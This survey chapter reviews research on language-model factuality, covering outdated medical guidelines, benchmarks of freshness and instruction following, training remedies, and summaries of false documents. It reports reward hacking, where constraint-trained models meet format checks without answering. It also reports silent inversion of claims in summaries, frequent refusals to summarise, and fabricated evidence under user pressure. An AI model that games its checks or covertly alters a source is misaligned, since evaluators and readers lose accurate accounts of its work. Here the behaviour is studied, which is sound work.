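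One multiple-choice benchmark started from 23,195 candidate papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles. Language models were used to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and 721 differences between a current guideline and an older one each became a question. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that appear in neither guideline, and "I don't know". Each question names the year of the guideline, so changing the year changes the correct answer.

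When asked about the current guideline, GPT-5 chose the right option 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the two invented options 2.9%. So about five in six of its wrong recommendations had once been right. Smaller models also chose outdated advice more often than invented advice, but by a smaller margin.

The strongest models rarely chose "I don't know". GPT-5 chose it for 2.5% of questions and GPT-4.1 never did, while the older GPT-4o chose it for 36.7%.

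Accuracy was gradually lower for questions whose current guideline was more recent, with no sudden drop at the model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues explain that established guidelines have had more time to accumulate citations, so they appear more often in the training text. This fits the idea of an effective cutoff that differs from the stated one. A guideline usually rests on trials that came out years earlier, and a model that has learned about the trials may be able to pick the recommendation from a list. The absence of a drop therefore doesn't mean that models knew guidelines from after their cutoffs.

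When the question was about the older guideline instead, accuracy fell to 25–54% of what it had been. GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7% in one comparison, and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.4%, close to random guessing among the four recommendations. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget superseded knowledge.

The models may instead retain the old advice but fail to use the year. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time when it was wrong for the year in the question and about 38% of the time when it was right, so the year changed some of its answers. But a model that had learned both guidelines and their dates would have switched nearly every time. The multiple-choice test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because forgetting the old guideline and failing to use the year both lead to the newer answer.

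Guan and colleagues also tracked individual recommendations over time. For topics with exactly two guidelines, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, according to the most recent guideline on or before a given year. They asked this about both the old and the new recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026, which makes 54 yes-or-no answers per topic. Ideally, the model accepts the old recommendation until the year of the new guideline, and only the new one from then on. The percentages are based on 55 topics.

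| Pattern | What the model does | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-Transition-Point | Switches at the right time | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Wrong-Transition-Point | Switches in the wrong year | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Only-Know-Latest | Accepts only the new advice, in every year | 12.7% | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Only-Know-Prior | Accepts only the old advice, in every year | 0% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
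| All-True | Accepts both in every year | 0% | 5.5% | 52.7% |
| All-False | Rejects both in every year | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Inconsistency | Anything else | 78.2% | 63.6% | 34.5% |

GPT-5 changed its answer at the right time on two of 55 topics. A model with the "Only-Know-Latest" pattern applies the latest advice to earlier years. This is dangerous for anyone reviewing old decisions, because a reviewer who relied on the model would judge a doctor in 2010 by advice that nobody had yet given. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with everything on more than half of the topics, which is the only reason it appears the most consistent.

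The 78% figure for GPT-5 probably overstates its inconsistency. With 54 answers per topic, a model that followed one of the patterns but erred at random on 1% of answers would produce a flawless pattern only 58% of the time. If the classification allows no stray answers, the other 42% would count as inconsistent. The ideal pattern is also questionable for the early years. If the older guideline dates from 2015, no guideline in the comparison existed in 2003, so a model might reasonably reject both statements for that year, which matches none of the named patterns. The multiple-choice results don't have these problems, so they are the better evidence that models have difficulty with superseded advice.

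### Chatbots and recent events

Benchmarks that test knowledge of current facts need answers that are kept up to date. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced an early one, FreshQA, whose developers update the answers regularly. Its 600 questions fall into four groups: facts that never change, facts that change over several years, facts that change within a year, and questions with a false premise. In 2023, models of all sizes did badly on fast-changing facts and false premises. Most had no access to search, so they were expected to do badly on facts from after their training cutoffs.

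Search didn't immediately solve the problem in commercial products. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that in December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Some answers gave facts that were no longer true. According to Tech.co's *Study*, ChatGPT still named Rishi Sunak as prime minister five months after he lost the election, and Copilot still named Nicola Sturgeon as First Minister of Scotland, a post she had left in 2023.

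By 2026 chatbots had become much better at answering straightforward questions about current events. One study collected 12,600 answers from six commercial chatbots to 2,100 questions about that day's news, in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, according to the researchers' summary on the Social Science Research Council's site. Accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) similarly describes the chatbots as fragile when prompts are imperfect. Users asking about breaking news often have some detail wrong, so the 90% figure probably overstates the accuracy they would get.

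Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how quickly new information reaches large language models. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

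Most of the errors concerned fake or mislabelled pictures, but some were mistakes about time. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook a video of a march in September 2025 for one of a march in May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did so after the fact check appeared. Grok first attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, it dropped the quotation but wrongly added that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

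The fact check clearly helped in several cases. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself afterwards, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they rejected other claims. Without such a citation, it is harder to say what caused a correction, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so the 39 errors aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

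The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, presumably when most of the fact checks were already online, so the results are a poor guide to how Gemini would have answered before the fact checks were published.

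Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a more systematic benchmark. For ten weeks the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. One of the five criteria, timeliness, covers both whether an answer is current and whether the model recognises that its information may be out of date. Benchmarks rarely test for this recognition, and most grade only the facts in an answer.

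Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. This mistake is related, since judging a claim can require knowing where it applies as well as when. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank the chatbots on timeliness, but repeating them daily can show the day an answer changes, which a single test can't.

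### Putting dates into training

The most direct remedy is to tell the model when each training text was written. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra et al., 2022) added the date to the text during pretraining. The resulting models learned facts from the training period better, were better calibrated about facts from later years, and could be updated with new data without retraining from scratch. With dates attached, "Theresa May is prime minister" and "Boris Johnson is prime minister" no longer conflict. The experiments used models far smaller than today's, and a web page's date is often missing or wrong, so it isn't clear how much the method would help at current scale.

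Temporal alignment trains a pretrained model to answer as if it were a chosen year. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama 2, using questions paired with the answers that were right in that year. Aligning the model to 2022 gave a relative improvement of up to 62% in its accuracy for that year, even when the questions didn't mention a date. Aligning it to 2010 raised its accuracy for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. So the model had stored much of the right information but was using the wrong year by default. However, alignment can't supply facts from after the pretraining cutoff, and a model aligned to 2022 will keep answering as if it were 2022 in later years.

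Bajpai and colleagues developed a training method for TeCFaP called CoTSeLF, which has two stages. In the first, the model learns to complete the dated sentences and to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct completions and correct judgements about paraphrases. One version penalises a wrong completion more if it is further away in time. If the right answer is in position *t* of a sequence that ends at position *n*, and the model gives a later item in position *u*, the penalty is

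(*u* − *t*) / (*n* − *t*)

For the six prime ministers, if the right answer is Johnson, the penalty is 1/3 for Truss, 2/3 for Sunak and 1 for Starmer. A smaller penalty for a closer answer is sensible for training but less so for a user, who gets a wrong name either way.

CoTSeLF beat the best alternative by 12.7% on factuality, 10.9% on consistency and 90.4% on the joint score. These appear to be relative gains, so the joint score could still be low after nearly doubling.

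Bajpai and Chakraborty trained Llama 3.1 8B to connect dates and events explicitly. The model learns to find the event that began on a given date, or the date of a given event, and to reason from what it finds. Their method, UnTRaP, raised the share of matching answers by 9.1 percentage points over the best alternative and the share of pairs with both answers right by 5.5 points. The gains are worthwhile but modest, and they may not carry over to questions such as the one about Elizabeth II, because the training examples have the same form as the test questions.

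Users can get more accurate answers by changing how they phrase a question, without retraining the model. Wallat and colleagues found that all six models did slightly better when the date came at the start of the question, and that rewording questions in line with their findings improved accuracy by up to 55% in relative terms. For example, a model is more likely to correctly answer "In 2019, who was prime minister?" than "Who was prime minister seven years ago?"

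### Editing facts and fetching new ones

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, locates a layer that helps produce the fact and makes a small, calculated change to its weights. It could make a model answer "Andy Burnham" instead of "Keir Starmer" with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

When a model is edited to name a new prime minister, its answers about who appoints the cabinet and about the prime minister's age and constituency should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested about 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often failed to update such related answers. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu et al., 2024) found that repeated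 edits also weakened models on unrelated tasks, including reasoning and question answering.

Most editing methods also have the side effect of replacing the old fact, even though it remains true for the earlier period. After the edit, the right answer for May 2026 is still Keir Starmer. Yin and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, found that edited models learned the new fact but largely forgot the historical one. Such an edit moves a model towards the "Only-Know-Latest" pattern and does not help it know today's date.

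Retrieval avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the model's weights. It is also the only remedy here that can provide facts from after the cutoff without somebody preparing each one in advance. Vu and colleagues put search results into the prompt from oldest to newest, which greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA.

Search helps less when the user wants an older fact. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can search the medical literature. The table shows accuracy on questions about current and older guidelines.

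| Model | Tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

The best combination still got almost half of the questions about older guidelines wrong. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline, but a general web search had added documents that disagreed with it. Search engines tend to favour recent and popular pages, which helps with questions about the present but makes questions about an earlier year, such as 2018, harder to answer. To choose correctly among such documents, a model must compare their dates with the date in the question, so retrieval does not remove the need for temporal awareness.

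## Instruction consistency

A model can have the right fact, correctly dated, and still fail the user by not doing what the user asked. An answer can fall short of this last of Zhou and colleagues' four requirements in three ways:

- **Wrong task.** The model answers a question that the user wanted translated.
- **Broken limit.** The model does the right task but misses a requirement on length, format, subject or tone, for example by writing three sentences when the user wanted one.
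- **Irrelevant addition.** The model names the prime minister, then lists every constituency he has represented.

Xu, Hu and colleagues' taxonomy of hallucinations has separate categories for responses that perform the wrong task and responses that break a limit set in the instructions. It has no category for true statements that the instructions didn't ask for, unless those statements are redundant or disjointed.

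### Limits that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. Examples are "answer with at most *N* words", "do not use any commas" and "put the entire output in JSON", a data format that other programs can read. Checking these instructions doesn't depend on judgments that people will disagree about, such as whether an answer is funny enough.

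Each prompt consists of an ordinary request with one to three instructions attached. A language model removed illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and reworded the remaining prompts. The researchers then checked every prompt by hand.

If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make even a simple exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts an answer if it passes after removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that is over the word limit, because removing a line shortens it.

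Per-constraint accuracy is the share of all instructions that a model follows, while per-prompt accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% per constraint and 76.9% per prompt under strict scoring.

The gap between how often a model meets each constraint and how often it meets all of them grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability *a*, and failures are independent, it meets all *k* of them with probability *aᵏ*. With five constraints and *a* = 95%, it meets all five about 77% of the time. To meet all five 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

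Failures may also cluster in difficult prompts, which raises per-prompt accuracy. The model in this example would succeed on 95% of prompts if its failures always fell in the same prompts, and on 75% if they never overlapped. In practice, failures seem to cluster little on IFEval. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B followed 647 of 834 instructions and got 380 of 541 prompts entirely right, so its 187 failures were spread over 161 prompts (*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026).

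The programs that grade IFEval responses don't check whether an answer is true. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so it would pass an answer that named the wrong person.

### IFBench and current scores

By 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts based on real conversations with chatbots. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French.

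Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but some of it may reflect a harder test, since Pyatkin and colleagues chose challenging constraints.

Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. On the older test, LLM Stats' *IFEval* page ranks Qwen3.5-27B first with 95.0%.

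General ability is a poor guide to IFBench scores. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed the benchmark, reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Three Claude models scored only 54–59%, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and that progress in those areas rarely improves instruction following. All these models now have successors.

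### Meeting the limits without answering

A model can satisfy every constraint without answering the question. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models the IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. Three judge models then rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the underlying request.

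All the models tested did well without constraints. When constraints were added, the models that satisfied more of them tended to give worse answers. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full marks on IFBench but scored 2.00 for quality.

Following some constraints unavoidably lowers the quality of an answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary will almost certainly break that rule. A low IFBench score therefore doesn't show whether a model overlooked a constraint or gave priority to a readable answer.

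Judge models can check requirements that programs can't. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses code to check hard constraints, such as length and format, and a judge model to check soft constraints, such as style and coherence. Many benchmarks also give the judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria for each task. One criterion can be that the response answers the question, which would catch "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

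Rubric-based tests show the same gap between single criteria and whole tasks. On one such benchmark, AdvancedIF, Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B met 70% of the individual criteria but had an overall pass rate of only 31%. The scores also depend on the judge, and even the best judge that Liu, Xue and colleagues compared was often wrong about broken instructions.

### Separating instruction errors from other errors

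When a model gives a wrong answer, the cause may be its knowledge, its reasoning or its handling of the instruction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to test these separately, with 9,448 items in 65 tasks. The items cover four types of error:

- **Missing knowledge (2,078 items).** The model lacks the information. These items include news from after most of the models' cutoffs, private information and invented entities.
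- **Wrong knowledge (1,933 items).** The model has stored something false or outdated, or confuses two people or things.
- **Reasoning (2,995 items).** The prompt contains the necessary facts, but the model fails to combine them correctly.
- **Instruction following (2,442 items).** The model breaks an explicit limit on length, language, format or wording.

They tested 24 models. The table gives error rates for five of them, in per cent, so lower is better.

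| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.0 | 25.5 | 54.5 | 23.4 | 29.4 |

Wu and colleagues call all of these "hallucination rates", so a missed word limit counts as a hallucination. For open-ended tasks, the rate is the share of marks lost, so an answer that scores four out of five counts as 20%.

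DeepSeek-R1 followed instructions better than Claude Opus 4.5 but did worse on everything else. Across all 24 models, the ranking on wrong knowledge was most similar to the ranking on reasoning and least similar to the ranking on instructions. This supports reporting instruction errors separately, because a single average would hide the difference. However, the instruction and reasoning categories overlap, since 300 of the instruction items involve mathematical reasoning.

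Wu and colleagues also tested whether reducing one type of error increases another. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the standard Instruct version and with a version fine-tuned on worked solutions to school maths problems.

| Version | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Instructions | Maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.0% | 43.2% | 35.3% | 95.0% |
| Instruct | 11.8% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 95.2% |
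| Fine-tuned on maths | 29.6% | 67.0% | 61.9% | 89.1% |

The maths training reduced reasoning errors by six points but increased instruction errors by 27 and wrong-knowledge errors by 24. Wu and colleagues conclude that common remedies involve trade-offs, but the result is better evidence that narrow training damages a small model's other abilities. The Instruct version showed almost no trade-off, improving on three measures and losing only 0.2 points on the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rates of all 24 models on both reasoning and instructions, so a model can be good at both.

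### Summarising a false document

Truthfulness and instruction consistency can conflict when a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a false claim, because a faithful summary has to include the claim.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested what models do in this case. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and in the style of an institutional report. The documents in a pair differ only in the main claim, which the model should agree with in one and disagree with in the other. Some claims are false or harmful statements about health, science or social groups, and others are factual or mathematical errors. A control group covers political, moral and open scientific questions on which the models should have no firm view.

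They asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence. A judge model then labelled the summaries. The table illustrates some of the labels with a document reporting that a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Summary | Counts as faithful | Reader can see the model's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "A study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5." | Yes | No |
| The same, with a separate note that this contradicts arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
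| "According to the document, 2 + 2 = 5." | No (hedging) | Barely |
| "A study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5. However, the answer is 4." | No (correction) | Yes |
| A refusal to summarise | No | Yes |
| "A study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4." | No (silent inversion) | No |

The main measure is the gap between a model's faithfulness rate on documents it agrees with and its rate on documents it disagrees with. Every model was more faithful when it agreed, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones in the same family. In the control group, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time.

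A silent inversion is the most harmful response because it misleads the reader about the document and gives them no reason to check it. For documents on health, science and social groups, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model silently inverted 46.9% of the claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 1.3% and refused to summarise 46.6%. Gemma 3 27B added a separate note to 24.4% of its summaries. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead anyone, so the gap is a poor measure of how often models mislead their readers.

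The labels also overstate the problem by counting accurate reports such as "According to the document, 2 + 2 = 5" as failures, even though they don't endorse the claim. This matters for the test on real text, in which seven models summarised 328 posts containing health misinformation. When the models didn't reason first, between 37% and 46% of the summaries counted as unfaithful, but the most common failure was hedging. Only two of the 4,592 responses, including those with reasoning, were silent inversions. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that claims in informal posts are less forceful than those in the institutional documents.

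Most of the gap appeared during post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, it was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after preference training. On the sensitive topics, the model's silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging stayed below 5%. Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference data teach models to treat a faithful summary of an objectionable document as the worse response. When they rebuilt the training pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated the preference training on a smaller model, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the preference data cause part of the problem.

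Instructing models to report only what the document states was less reliable. It improved the median model's faithfulness by 8.8 points but made five of the fifteen models tested less faithful. Gemma 3 12B lost 6.6 points, largely because the instruction also banned the notes it had used to disagree openly with claims it reported.

### Questions with false premises

The conflict also arises in ordinary questions. "Why did Michael Gove resign as prime minister?" calls for a reason, but any reason would be false because Gove never held the office. A truthful reply corrects the premise.

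Questions with false premises are common. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", about a quarter of which have a false premise. The models tested answered the questions with false premises as fluently as the sound ones. When asked directly whether a premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.84 for false premises and 0.93 for true ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

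In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether reasoning before answering helps. They turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels of pressure. For a claim that Gove was prime minister, the levels would run from a neutral question ("Was Gove ever prime minister?") through increasingly confident questions to a demand for an article, with citations, about his time as prime minister.

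Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2–11 percentage points. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% at the highest pressure level. They also gave fewer neutral answers, so their wrong answers were more decisive.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the request was for an article or report.

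The failure rate at the highest level is hard to interpret because a response that does what the user asked counts as an error. A user preparing for a debate, for example, may want the best case for a claim they know to be false. Fabricated evidence is still a failure, since even a one-sided article shouldn't cite studies that don't exist.

*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that methods for rejecting false premises consistently reduced accuracy on questions with true ones, mainly because a fact-checking step rejected premises it couldn't verify. Overall accuracy fell because most questions have true premises.

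Suppose, for example, that a quarter of questions have false premises, and a model handles 60% of those and 90% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%. If a checking step raises accuracy on the false-premise questions to 80% but lowers it to 80% on the others, overall accuracy falls to 80%. The step could still be worthwhile in medicine, where accepting a false premise may do much more harm than questioning a true one.

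### What a model should do

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish requests to report a source from requests for advice. A model asked to summarise a document that recommends drinking bleach should report the recommendation, but if asked "Should I drink bleach?" it should say no. They consider a response faithful if the model openly states its disagreement with the source, but not if it covertly changes the content.

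This seems right, and it mostly resolves the conflict between truthfulness and instruction consistency. "The document recommends drinking bleach" is a true statement about the document. A short note that bleach is poisonous is also true, and relevant enough that it shouldn't count as unrequested material.

Adding notes can break the requested format. Zahraei and colleagues asked for a single sentence, which leaves little room for a note, and a program that expects JSON may fail if a warning follows the JSON. In such cases the developer could provide a separate field for warnings. People who already know that a document is false, such as fact-checkers collecting rumours, may not need the notes and should be able to turn them off.

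The other objection is that the model may be wrong. A model with a June 2026 cutoff might add a note to an article about Prime Minister Andy Burnham saying that Keir Starmer is prime minister. Zahraei and colleagues observed similar misplaced suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it reasoned before summarising, it often treated documents as parodies or thought experiments, and even when the document's claim was true, only 42.4% of its summaries were faithful. But an incorrect note does less damage than an incorrect silent change, because the reader can still see the original claim and check it.

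When a question has a false premise, the model should correct it before answering, since an answer that accepts the premise would mislead the user. If the model can't verify the premise, it can say so and give a conditional answer, which avoids rejecting true premises just because the model has no record of them.

### Training models to follow instructions

In reinforcement learning, developers can use the programs that check constraints to reward each response according to how many constraints it meets. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no human raters, and a program can easily create new combinations of constraints.

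Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way, with up to five or six constraints per prompt. They used the 25 constraint types from IFEval and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. The table compares the model before and after this training, and includes a version trained with an additional reward for general quality.

| Test | Before | Constraint rewards | With quality reward |
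|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general response quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | – |

The improvement on IFBench shows that the training carried over to unfamiliar constraints. But the model also learned to neglect the request itself. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. One prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices to maximise profit, and required keywords, highlighting and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

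Pyatkin and colleagues based the quality reward on a reward model trained on preferences. A response that met at least one constraint gained a point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This reward restored most of the quality but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

Yoon and colleagues looked for a cheaper fix that needs no extra reward model. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and response *y*, Bayes' rule gives

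P(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *y*, *x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

The checking programs approximate the first factor, whether the response meets the constraints. The ordinary reward does not include the second, how likely the response is as a reply to the request without the constraints. For example, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets the constraint but is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

Simply rewarding likelihood doesn't work, because the model learns to write predictable, repetitive text. Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, set the lower and upper limits. During training:

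- A response below the range gets only the reward for meeting constraints.
- A response within the range also gets a small bonus, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- A response above the range gets nothing.

The table gives averages on IFBench for five small models, with quality rated by a judge model.

| Training | Constraint score | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
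| Constraint rewards | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept less than half of the gain in following constraints but avoided the loss of quality. It also carried over better to rubric-based tests, where it beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 for ordinary constraint rewards. All five models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much the method would help a frontier model.

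Developers can also include soft constraints in the reward by having a judge model check them. *VerIF* (2025) combines a judge with code checks. A model trained with both scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the judge. On CFBench, another instruction-following test, removing the judge lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the code checks made almost no difference. A judge therefore seems essential for instructions that are harder to check with code.

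There is less evidence on factual accuracy. After training with constraint rewards, Pyatkin and colleagues' model lost 2.3 points on MMLU, which suggests a small loss of usable knowledge. But MMLU is multiple choice, so it doesn't measure whether the model invents more facts when writing its own text. In Wu and colleagues' test, the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B made fewer wrong-knowledge errors than the base version, but its training covered much more than following instructions. Zahraei and colleagues found that a later stage of training with verifiable rewards did little to correct models' unfaithful summaries. This is to be expected, since those rewards don't check whether a summary matches its source.

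## Factuality with documents and web search

A model that can look things up depends less on its parametric knowledge, but Zhou and colleagues describe three difficulties in using the text it finds. The text may conflict with what the model learned in training. It may contain noise, such as outdated passages, details about something else, or the same fact in several wordings. It may also be so long that the model misses the relevant sentence or fails to combine facts from several documents.

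Web search halved one leading model's error rate on HalluHard, the test of cited claims in long answers, but models with search still often cited real sources that didn't support what they wrote. When every document they receive is false, even the best models repeat the falsehood about a quarter of the time.

### When memory and documents disagree

How a model should respond to a document depends on whether the document is correct and whether the model's memory is correct. In the table, the model has a June 2026 cutoff and the user asks in December 2026.

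| Question | From memory | In the document | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was UK prime minister on 1 September 2022? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |
| Who is prime minister now? | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham, in a speech from October 2026 | Follow the document |
| Who was prime minister on 1 September 2022? | Boris Johnson | Michael Gove, in a doctored page | Keep to Johnson and mention the conflict |
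| Who is prime minister now? | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer, in a list from May 2025 | Search again, or warn that both sources are old |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 3 July | 2 May, on a page about a namesake | Abstain |

The fourth case shows that agreement between the model's memory and a document can be weak evidence. Starmer is the answer in both because both date from before Burnham took office. For facts that change, the model should compare the document's date with its own cutoff. A page from October 2026 is better evidence than the model's memory, but a page from May 2025 may be worse.

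In ordinary use, simply following the document is hard to improve on. Suppose a model's memory is right on 80% of questions and the documents are right on 95%, independently of each other. Both are then right on 76% of questions, only the document on 19%, only the memory on 4%, and neither on 1%. A model that always followed the document would be right 95% of the time, and one that always chose correctly between the two would be right 99% of the time. But a model that rejected every false document, along with a quarter of the true ones that contradicted its memory, would be right only about 94% of the time. Doubting documents improves accuracy only if the model is good at telling which ones are false, or if false documents are common.

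Irrelevant documents seem to be a smaller problem for leading models. In another part of TRC Bench, Zhou and colleagues asked 50 questions that required two relevant documents, and added either one irrelevant document or eight. With eight, the score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 13.4% lower than with one for the smallest Qwen model. For GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, it changed by between −3.2% and +3.3%, which could easily be chance with so few questions. The order of the documents can also matter. Zhou and colleagues describe research on a method called Stable-RAG, which found that shuffling the other documents could change an answer substantially even when the right document stayed at the top.

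### The FACTS suite

The *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, which Google DeepMind launched with Kaggle in December 2025, has four parts and tests models separately with and without outside material.

| Part | Questions | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 2,104 | Only the question | The answer matches the reference answer |
| Search | 1,884 | A web search tool | The answer matches the reference answer |
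| Grounding | 1,719 | A document of up to 32,000 tokens | The document supports every claim that needs support, and the response does what the user asked |
| Multimodal | 1,522 | An image | The response covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing |

The overall FACTS score is the average of the four accuracies. Kaggle runs the tests and keeps about half the questions private to limit contamination.

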